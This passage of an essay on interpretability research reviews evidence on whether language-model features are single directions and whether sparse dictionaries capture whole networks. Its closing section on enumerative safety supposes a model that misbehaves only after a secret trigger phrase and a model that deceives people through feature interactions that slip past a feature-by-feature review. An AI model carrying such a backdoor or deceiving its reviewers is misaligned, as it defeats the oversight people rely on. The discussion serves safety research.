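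Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the ring at constant speed in an early layer. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The regions of low sensitivity formed seven spokes out from the centre. They conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle. They acknowledge that the scores of the weekday tokens explain part of the pattern, and that researchers don't know how reliably low sensitivity identifies ordinary activations. But an experiment on web text doesn't depend on sensitivity. After they subtracted the shift that each context caused in all seven days alike, the activations formed seven clusters, with little between them.

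Llama also doesn't seem to add days by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. When they patched the part of the activation that holds the sum from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, the model often answered February. Patching from the month question into an addition problem made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. The sum appears after layer 18, but a circle of months can't be found reliably at that position until layers 22 to 25.

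These results are compatible with the patching experiments of Engels and colleagues. Later layers get the month or day in the question from the plane, and the model then does the addition in a different format. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B, though, so Mistral may work differently.

### A spiral for numbers

The format that Llama uses for addition also contains circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as

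h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where the matrix C assigns a direction in activation space to each of the nine terms. The first term grows with the number, while each cosine and sine pair goes around a circle once every T numbers. With a single circle, this would trace a spiral like a spring, or helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the full version a generalized helix. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit. The one with period 2 isn't really a circle, because the sine is zero for every whole number. It separates odd numbers from even ones along a single line.

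To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they patched the helix's approximation of a into a prompt with a different first number and measured how far the score of the correct answer rose. Patching in the helix raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the whole activation, 6.13 for principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial in a. Removing the helix's dimensions hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. On three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the principal components did better than the helix, so the models probably have other number features.

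Feucht and colleagues provide the best evidence that a language model uses the angle itself. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama, about 0.2% of the layer, that fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. When the model answers "four hours after 18:00", the neurons with period 10 write vectors into one plane, and the angle of their total corresponds to the last digit of 22. Removing all 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting the angles to those of a different sum moved the model's answers towards that sum, even for months and weekdays. However, they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, so other information about the sum must also matter.

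Other features have curved representations too. Lee and colleagues' survey lists a spiral for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B, and Gurnee and others at Anthropic have reported a curve in a counting task.

### Codes that use size instead of direction

A circular feature has a plane of its own, but Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that does not, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry everything forward in a single activation, to memorize and repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 possible tokens. All the networks reached at least 95% accuracy.

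One would expect each position in the sequence to have its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues tested this by swapping a subspace between two sequences and checking whether the network then repeated the sequence with the intended tokens replaced. They also tested subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and a scheme in which each token has a single vector for all positions, with a size that depends on the position. The table gives the share of interventions that produced the intended sequence.

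| Width of the activation | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each neighbouring pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One vector per token, scaled by position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Csordás and colleagues call the scaled code an onion representation, because the network reads it by peeling off layers. The first token has the largest vector, so the network can identify it despite the others. The network outputs that token, receives it back as input, subtracts that token's vector, and can then identify the second token.

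A small example shows why no direction corresponds to the second token. Let token A be (1, 0) and token B be (0, 1), and represent a two-token sequence by adding 0.1 times the second token's vector to the first's. The sequences AA, AB, BA and BB become (1.1, 0), (1, 0.1), (0.1, 1) and (0, 1.1). These points lie on a line in that order, so the second token alternates between A and B along it, and no threshold on a weighted sum of the coordinates can identify that token.

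The failure of the subspace swaps in small networks isn't conclusive by itself, because the method looked for subspaces at right angles and features in superposition would overlap. The probes are better evidence. At width 64, neither a linear probe nor a small neural network could decode the whole sequence at once. Decoders succeeded only if they removed each token before reading the next, as the original network does.

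So these networks both contain the onion shape and use it. However, they are tiny, and their task only requires recalling tokens in a fixed order, which suits this code particularly well. The scaled intervention also works in the widest networks, where each position has its own subspace, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion representation.

### Seven directions in one plane

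A defender of single directions could say that the features are "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, each with its own direction, and that "day of the week" isn't a feature. The seven directions lie in one plane, about 51 degrees apart, much as the 2022 toy model stored five features as the corners of a pentagon. If the vectors have unit length, Monday's has a dot product of 1 with its own direction, about 0.62 with those of Sunday and Tuesday, and a negative one with the rest. A neuron that computes ReLU(w·h − 0.7), where w is Monday's direction, is active only on Monday.

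Correlations in text could also explain why the days are in order. If the number of times two days occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the week, the table of these counts stays the same when every day moves forward by one, and its main patterns are sines and cosines. If neighbouring days occur together most often, the strongest pair of patterns completes one cycle per week, which puts the days on a circle in calendar order. In the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia word lists, the months formed a circle although the task involved no calendar arithmetic.

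This defence is testable. If the plane contains seven separate features, the points between two days shouldn't represent anything, and Gupta and colleagues found no evidence that the model uses them. If the activations lie on seven spokes, each spoke is a one-dimensional feature that is never active with the others, so the plane is reducible after all under the strict definition of Engels and colleagues. The circle would have been a much stronger counterexample if the points between days had represented continuous time.

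However, the defence only works if one day is active at a time. If a text activated both "Monday" and "Thursday", the sum of their vectors would have a dot product of 0.10 with each of their directions and 0.40 with the Tuesday and Wednesday directions, so the network would read neither day correctly. Gupta and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activations stayed near the spoke of one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even, by 21 to 27% at an even split. If the two features simply added, the activations would have landed between the days.

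The defence is less convincing for numbers. The neurons in Llama produce an angle that represents the sum, and this works because the last digits are evenly spaced and in order around the circle with period 10. Describing that circle as ten features, with one direction for each last digit, leaves out the spacing that the computation relies on.

### Features as small subspaces

Another defence is to allow a feature more than one dimension. Csordás and colleagues separate two parts of the linear representation hypothesis: that features are directions whose contributions add up, and that each feature is one-dimensional. They report that Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the 2022 toy model, considers the first part more important. Engels and colleagues also regard their circles as linear in this wider sense. Their amended superposition hypothesis is

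h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + V_d f_d

where each fᵢ is now a short list of numbers (two for a circle) and the columns of Vᵢ span that feature's subspace. The features have to be sparse and irreducible, and the subspaces nearly orthogonal.

The claim that features can have more than one dimension rules something out only if the number of dimensions is limited. Without a limit, the whole m-dimensional activation could count as one feature, and the claim would be true of every network. The original claim, that every feature is a single direction, has a similar weakness. If any function of the input counts as a feature, each entry of the activation is a feature with its own direction, and no circular representation could be a counterexample.

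Even if near-orthogonality is the only requirement, a layer can hold a great many features only if each one occupies few dimensions. In 2,304 dimensions, the closest pair of directions from two random planes typically has a cosine of about 0.04, so planes pack almost as well as lines. For two random 100-dimensional subspaces, the cosine is about 0.4.

With a stated limit of, say, three dimensions, the amended claim rules out the onion code, in which every position uses the same subspace. Treating the entire memorized sequence as one feature would not avoid this, because that feature's subspace would have to contain the vectors of all 30 tokens, which would normally take 30 dimensions. The amended claim also rules out activations in which one feature's contribution depends on which others are present.

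The amendment also changes how much superposition one finds. The weekday plane holds seven features in two dimensions if each day is a feature, but if the day of the week is a single two-dimensional feature, the plane holds only that one and isn't overcrowded. Counting the latents of a sparse autoencoder can't settle which description is right, because the autoencoder would produce several latents in either case. Engels and colleagues explain that the sparsity penalty favours many directions spread around a circle over two directions that are both active at almost every point.

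### Whether the arrangement matters

Even if every feature had a direction, a list of features might leave out important information about how those directions are arranged. In a thought experiment by Jake Mendel, one of the researchers behind the shared-neuron constructions, a perfect sparse autoencoder has an accurate description of every latent. Someone receives only these descriptions, the texts on which each latent is active, and the fact that the directions are nearly orthogonal. That person could build an activation space with the same features in random directions. The days of the week would then no longer form a circle, and any computation that relied on the circle would fail. Sending the full list of directions would fix this, but Mendel considers that list an unexplained table of numbers.

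He concluded that superposition is at best an incomplete theory of activation spaces and might need replacing. He also pointed out that related latents lie near one another, and that a latent in a small dictionary often splits into several similar ones in a larger dictionary. If the latents' descriptions contained all the important structure, their positions should look random.

One of Engels's co-authors replied that interesting geometry hadn't seemed common. The team had looked at about 2,000 clusters from Mistral 7B, and only the days of the week and the months clearly had interesting structure, though their methods may have missed others. A commenter suggested that two-dimensional plots favour shapes that people can recognize, so more complicated shapes could easily go unnoticed.

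Another commenter questioned how much information about the feature directions a supporter of superposition may include. The dot products between all pairs of directions determine the whole arrangement up to a rotation of the space. If the supporter may include all of them, nothing is missing, but the theory explains none of the structure. The commenter proposed a more substantive version, in which the total interference a feature receives matters but not which features cause it, and thought the evidence had falsified it.

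Mendel's argument is compatible with the format claim, because a direction in an orderly arrangement is still a direction. But if the network uses that arrangement, the argument refutes the idea that any nearly orthogonal arrangement would serve it equally well. Llama's addition neurons seem to use such an arrangement, whereas the evidence that networks use the weekday circle is much weaker.

The thought experiment may also understate what the recipient could work out. The texts on which each latent is active show which features occur together, and Prieto and colleagues' networks arranged the months in a circle from that kind of information alone. In such cases, the recipient could use a theory of how correlations determine geometry to recover the arrangement from the list. That would at least partly meet Mendel's request for a theory of feature positions, while still treating each feature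 as a single direction.

### More than a bag of features

Adding directions also loses the relations between features, as with the French review of a German film. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* describes several ways in which a network could keep them. To store an ordered pair of items x and y, it could multiply each by a different matrix:

r = Ax + By

A network can represent two items in one activation by multiplying the first item's features by a matrix A and the second's by a matrix B, then adding the results. A scene with a duck on a capybara then has a different activation from one with the capybara on the duck. If A and B are random rotations, a feature with direction v has the direction Av when it belongs to the first item and Bv when it belongs to the second. These directions are nearly orthogonal, so a dot product with either one can detect the feature in the corresponding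 item. Attention layers do something similar, because they multiply what they copy from other positions by a matrix.

This scheme satisfies the format claim if "the first item is a duck" counts as a feature, but violates it if the feature is "duck", which now has two directions. A sparse autoencoder would find both, and Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. The duplicates could also explain why the best direction for detecting a property is often not the best one for steering. Suppose v represents toxic content in the current word and Av represents toxic content in the previous one. A probe trained only on the last words of prompts might find Av, while the toxicity of the next word depends mostly on v. Wattenberg and Viégas describe this explanation as speculative, and the example doesn't come from a real network.

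The onion code is roughly a special case of the same formula, with one matrix per position that shrinks each token's vector without turning it. Therefore, when a network combines features by adding transformed copies, the format claim depends on whether the transformations move the copies into different directions.

Other schemes store a relation across two or more activations. In BERT, an older language model, the distance between two words in a sentence's grammatical tree can be recovered from the relative positions of their activations, so neither activation needs a direction for "three steps apart". This doesn't show that BERT uses the information, but if a network does use it, a catalogue of the directions at each word would miss the relation.

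### Which version survives

The small recurrent networks are a counterexample to the claim that all neural networks represent every feature they use as a single direction, and also to the subspace version if the subspaces' dimension is limited. Csordás and colleagues suggest that large language models might develop similar codes, since they too have to fit many features into a limited width, but they did not test this.

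In language models, the number circles refute the claim that every feature is a single direction if the last digit of a number counts as one feature. The claim holds if each possible last digit counts as a separate feature, but then it no longer describes the variable that the neurons compute with. The subspace version fits this case better and has no demonstrated counterexample in a language model. It could still fail if researchers found a code based on magnitude, or a relation that the model uses but that no single activation represents.

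None of this shows what share of features are single directions, so Smith's "vast majority" remains possible. The scarcity of interesting clusters in Mistral supports it only slightly, because the search started from a sparse autoencoder's directions and relied on people recognizing shapes in plots. Weekdays are also an awkward test because there are only seven. A property that varies continuously, such as colour, would distinguish the two descriptions better. If ordinary text produced points between two colours, and those points affected the output as intermediate shades should, a list of separate directions would describe the network's representation poorly. Gupta and colleagues leave that experiment for future work.

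## Whether the directions account for the whole network

The completeness claim requires a dictionary to account for everything its network does. No published dictionary does this yet, since networks predict text less well when a dictionary's reconstructions replace their original activations.

If the directions account for the whole network, then as researchers train larger dictionaries, the dictionaries should settle on one set of features, and the part of each activation that they miss should shrink towards zero. Researchers should also be able to explain the network's output on a given input from its features alone.

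### Whether dictionaries agree

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2. The larger dictionaries contained both new latents and latents that looked like combinations of more basic directions. Of the 1,536 latents in the second smallest dictionary, 657 resembled nothing in the smallest, and adding latents of this kind to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions. A second autoencoder, trained on the 49,152 directions of one dictionary, rebuilt each from about four of 2,304 more basic directions and explained 55% of the variance. By the earlier formula for noise, random directions would explain about 5%. The second autoencoder rebuilt the latent for Albert Einstein as a sum of directions for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity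 and words starting with a capital E.

Dictionaries of the same size also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that they shared 30% of their latents. They also trained nine dictionaries of 32,768 latents on a small Pythia model. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in the other eight, which amounts to over 100,000 directions found in only one run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and found more agreement. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% in at most 5% of them. Removing these unstable latents raised the model's loss by much less than removing a quarter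 as many stable ones.

So no single dictionary is the network's own list of features, but such a list may exist and the method may be failing to find it. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data the true list existed, and three of four designs missed almost all of it. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data in which 20 features lay in one plane. Their dictionaries kept finding the plane but chose different directions inside it, and a list of planes could still be complete. It is less clear that this explains GPT-2, where the unstable directions spread over roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions rather than a small subspace. Most of the stable latents disappeared in a GPT-2 with random weights, so they probably reflect something the network learned.

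### A theory on which dictionaries should agree

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the disagreement is compatible with a true list. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of M, and that the inputs include every combination of K features at varied strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K active latents. A dictionary with fewer than M directions would need at least 2K active latents on some inputs.

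Smith's coloured shapes seem to contradict this only because every strength in his example is 1, which lets his nine-latent dictionary describe a red circle with one latent instead of two. If a shape can be strongly red and weakly circular, its activation might be 2r + c. No multiple of r + c matches that, so a dictionary of combinations needs extra latents.

The theory also predicts that a dictionary too small to hold every feature should learn the most common ones first, so its latents should reappear in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using 90 million texts and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. For a dictionary of 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions in one model and 69% in the other had a close match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared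 26–59% of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15%.

They also looked at features that seem to get lost as dictionaries grow. A latent for words starting with "a" became less accurate in medium-sized dictionaries, which had separate latents for "ab" or "as", but its accuracy recovered in the largest ones. The drop in accuracy disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest. Splitting may therefore come partly from too tight a limit on active latents.

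This is the best evidence so far that dictionaries converge on something, but it concerns the features that are easiest to recover. There are about 2,970 persistent directions in vectors with 3,072 dimensions, and about 2,840 in vectors with 4,096. Because there are fewer directions than dimensions, dictionaries could agree on all of them without any superposition. The completeness claim also requires agreement on the rare features, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between runs fell as dictionaries grew. Both results could be true if dictionaries agree on the common features and disagree on the rest. Peng and colleagues' theorem guarantees recovery only for a feature that is more common, by some constant factor, than all the features beyond the dictionary's size combined, and it provides no test for whether a dictionary has found every feature.

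### What larger dictionaries still miss

Gao and colleagues, who trained the GPT-4 dictionary, found that reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows but levels off above zero. They speculated that activations contain some dense component, like noise, that no sparse sum captures.

Engels, Logan Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, took existing dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and fitted linear maps from the activations h to the errors h − ĥ. Some success is expected, because if a dictionary lacks a direction for French, its error on French text points along that direction, and a linear map can predict the error by detecting French in h. The maps explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. A linear readout of the error's squared length explained 70–95% of the variance in that squared length.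 Large dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

Nonlinear error is the part of the error that the map cannot predict. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with the number of active latents fixed, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same across several orders of magnitude in dictionary size. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat. A slower and more accurate method of choosing latents reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Putting either part back into the model restored predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so later layers do not ignore the nonlinear error.

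Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part of the error contains few undiscovered features. Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts doesn't show this by itself, because missing features can also look nonlinear. Suppose that missing features make up a share s of an activation's variance, spread evenly over its dimensions and uncorrelated with the rest. The best linear guess at the missing part is then s times the whole activation, which explains only a share s of the missing part's variance. At s = 0.15, 85% of an error made up entirely of missing features would look nonlinear. Better evidence is that the nonlinear part stayed about the same size in the middle layers as dictionaries grew. In this example, the nonlinear part would be s(1 − s) of the activation's variance, which falls from 0.13 to 0.05 as larger dictionaries bring s from 0.15 down to 0.05.

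The limit on active latents could also explain why some error remains as dictionaries grow. The nonlinear error shrank when dictionaries could use more latents at once. If a typical activation contains 100 features and the dictionary can use 60, adding directions helps only if the new ones represent combinations of features. The remaining error would then come from the experimenters' choice of sparsity, and the activations may still be sums of directions, though less sparse than researchers would like. So the prediction that the remainder would shrink has failed for dictionaries as people now train them, at least in those middle layers.

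### Explaining one answer at a time

Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, are an ambitious attempt to explain a large model's behaviour through its features. They use transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders except that they learn to predict a layer's output from its input. A transcoder can therefore stand in for the layer's computation, while an autoencoder only reconstructs its activations. In Anthropic's version, a latent that reads from one layer can write to all later ones.

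For a given prompt, the researchers replace the output of each layer of neurons with the transcoder's output. They copy the attention patterns (which positions read from which) from the original run. They also add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the true output and the transcoder's. With attention and the errors held fixed, each latent's input is a weighted sum of earlier latents and error terms, so the researchers can graph how much each contributes and prune the weak connections.

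The best-known example is a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku runs from Dallas to latents for Texas and then to Austin. Replacing the Texas latents with California ones made the model answer Sacramento.

The error terms make the graph reproduce the model's output exactly, and would do so even if every latent were useless. Removing them gives a fairer test of the latents. For a smaller model, the version built from transcoders without error terms chose the same next token as the original about half the time. For Haiku, with 30 million latents, the researchers reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

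Explaining the model's answers to a quarter of prompts is a real achievement, but showing that the directions account for the whole network would take more than a higher percentage. Each attribution graph covers one prompt and takes that prompt's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Dallas". A full account would need one set of rules from which we could derive the graph for any new prompt.

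### Knowledge that no part of the network states

Lewis Smith's objection to the strong hypothesis doesn't depend on these measurements. He takes it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued against the assumption that a system can only know what some part of it explicitly represents, the way a spreadsheet cell holds a number. Dennett proposed that knowledge can instead be represented tacitly, meaning that a system behaves as though it knows something although no part of it stands for that knowledge.

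One argument that representations can't explain everything a network does is that such an explanation leads to a regress. Suppose a person chooses a legal chess move by consulting a mental picture of the board. They still have to work out which moves are legal on the pictured board, and a picture of that picture would not help. At some point the system has to do the right thing without consulting another representation.

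Smith's other example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It could prefer move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep gave A the better average result. Smith grants that the choice must appear somewhere as a variable, but the reasons for it may not appear anywhere. He makes the same point about goals, since many animals act as if they were maximizing their number of descendants without representing that aim anywhere.

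AlphaZero is weak evidence about transformers, because its search is an ordinary program that runs outside the network. Smith offers it as proof that tacit knowledge is possible, and says he would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. AlphaZero also isn't clearly a counterexample to completeness, because its search keeps explicit numbers, such as the estimated value of each position it visits. Someone who listed those numbers and the rules for updating them would have described the search completely, even though no entry in the list would explain why one move was better than another.

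A smaller example shows the same thing inside a network. Suppose a single layer takes as input which of the 64 squares a knight stands on and raises the score of every square the knight can move to. The layer's features are the squares. No feature can represent the rule that knights move in an L shape, because a feature varies between inputs and the rule is the same for all of them. The rule is encoded in 336 nonzero weights, one for each possible knight move on the board. The features and their interactions together describe the layer completely, but a list of the features alone omits how knights move.

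So tacit knowledge makes the completeness claim less useful, though it doesn't refute it, because the claim includes interactions. If most of a model's competence lies in the interactions, a complete account might consist of a few million familiar features connected by billions of weights that nobody understands.

Showing that a transformer's knowledge is tacit in a stronger sense would require a behaviour that no account based on directions and their interactions could predict. The circles and spirals found so far do not meet this standard, since each occupies a small subspace that can be described. A failed search for a direction would not be enough either, because a poor search could miss a direction that exists.

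In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident, and that a title calling the hypothesis wrong would have been better. He now thinks the regress was probably always fatal to versions that give every feature a single human meaning. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, he asks, how does the feature understand the concept? He is also sceptical of the version that stays neutral about what the directions mean, but finds it more defensible. He thinks the strong view, once very widespread in interpretability, is now much less common.

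The regress is a good objection to the idea that finding a feature for Arabic explains how a model recognizes Arabic. Smith points out that a feature that responds to Arabic letters would need a quite different explanation from one that also responds to Arabic grammar. But the feature understands nothing by itself, so the regress can be answered by explaining how earlier layers compute it and what later layers do with it. The review gives arguments but no new experiments on transformers, so the change of title seems justified if the hypothesis is that a network is a list of meaningful features, but premature if it also includes the interactions between directions.

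### Looking for the units in the weights

If what a network knows lies largely in its weights, one could try to divide the weights into parts instead of the activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, take this approach, called parameter decomposition. They object that transcoders have a different form from the network they imitate, which makes it hard to connect a transcoder's account to the weights that actually do the computing. Their method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces and a remainder:

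W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece reads the activation along a direction v and writes its result along a direction u. The sum may have more pieces than W has rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition. The knight layer would divide into 64 pieces, each reading one square and writing to the squares a knight can reach from there. Only one of these pieces would be needed for a knight on e4.

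The method trains the pieces so that only a few are necessary on any one input and removing any combination of the others leaves the output unchanged. The combinations matter because pieces can cancel. If a decomposition contains a piece and its exact negative, removing both changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but removing only one may change the output drastically. With 20 unnecessary pieces there are about a million combinations, too many to try on every input. A 2025 version of the method sampled them at random. Bushnaq and colleagues search for the combinations whose removal changes the output most, and train the pieces so that removing those also leaves the output unchanged.

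Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million weights into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use. Compared with transcoders, the pieces gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, were about as easy to interpret, and showed less splitting. The method also works on attention layers, where it found pieces that span several attention heads, including a pair that detects "it" followed by a form of "to be". They drew attribution graphs between pieces for two behaviours, choosing a gendered possessive pronoun and closing a bracket. They also edited the model's weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions, which they present as a proof of concept.

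Gemma 2 2B has about 40 times as many weights as this model, so the results show that the method can work on a language model but give little evidence of how it behaves on a large one. *Weights Read and Write Features*, from September 2026, is another attempt to make parameter decomposition scale, by grounding the pieces in activation space.

Parameter decomposition only partly conflicts with the completeness claim. Every piece still reads one direction and writes another, so the disagreement is about what an account should list. A list of pieces includes what the network does with its features, and it cannot omit a mechanism entirely, because the pieces and the remainder add up to the weights. The raw weights are complete in this sense too, so the important questions are whether a few understandable pieces are enough on each input and how much ends up in the remainder. The sum also doesn't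 describe how the pieces interact through the network's nonlinear functions. Bushnaq and colleagues add that calling the pieces the network's true mechanisms requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

### Checking every feature for safety

Completeness matters to AI safety because of a plan that Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022, sometimes called enumerative safety. Researchers would list all of a model's features and check each one. If none of them could make the model lie, for example, researchers could conclude that it never will. Paulo and Belrose cite this hope as a reason to care whether different dictionaries contain the same features.

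The conclusion follows only if the list includes every cause of the model's behaviour. A dictionary with 99% of the features might lack the only one that mattered. Under Peng and colleagues' theory, dictionaries learn common features first, so they are more likely to miss rare ones. If a model misbehaved only after a secret phrase, the feature responsible would be very rare. A feature active on one token in a billion would appear about once in the billion tokens that Gerasimov and colleagues used to train each dictionary. If the phrase never occurred in the dictionary's training text, a larger dictionary would not help.

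A complete list of features would not be enough to show that a model is safe if the danger lay in how the features interact. A model could deceive people by predicting what they will believe and choosing words that lead to a useful result. It could do this with features for beliefs, words and results but none for deception, so a reviewer checking features one at a time would approve all of them. A safety review therefore has to cover the interactions too. It also needs each feature to have a meaning that a person can recognize, which a complete list doesn't guarantee.

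Looking for a particular worrying feature requires much less than accounting for the whole network. Smith separates existence proofs from exhaustive guarantees, and the refusal direction is an existence proof. Arditi and colleagues needed one direction and evidence that changing it changed the models' behaviour. They didn't need to know how many other features the models had, or whether those were directions. If someone found a direction that was active when a model stated things it represented as false, and removing it made the model more honest, that would be useful even if dictionaries missed half of the model's other features. But failing to find such a direction would be only weak evidence that the model was honest.

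Parameter decomposition changes this problem slightly because it splits up the model's weights. If a model has learned to respond to a secret phrase, the mechanism must be somewhere in the pieces or the remainder, even if the phrase never appears in the text used for the decomposition. It is probably in the remainder or in pieces that are not needed for any ordinary input. A researcher could look there first, though those parts would also contain whatever else the decomposition had failed to sort out.
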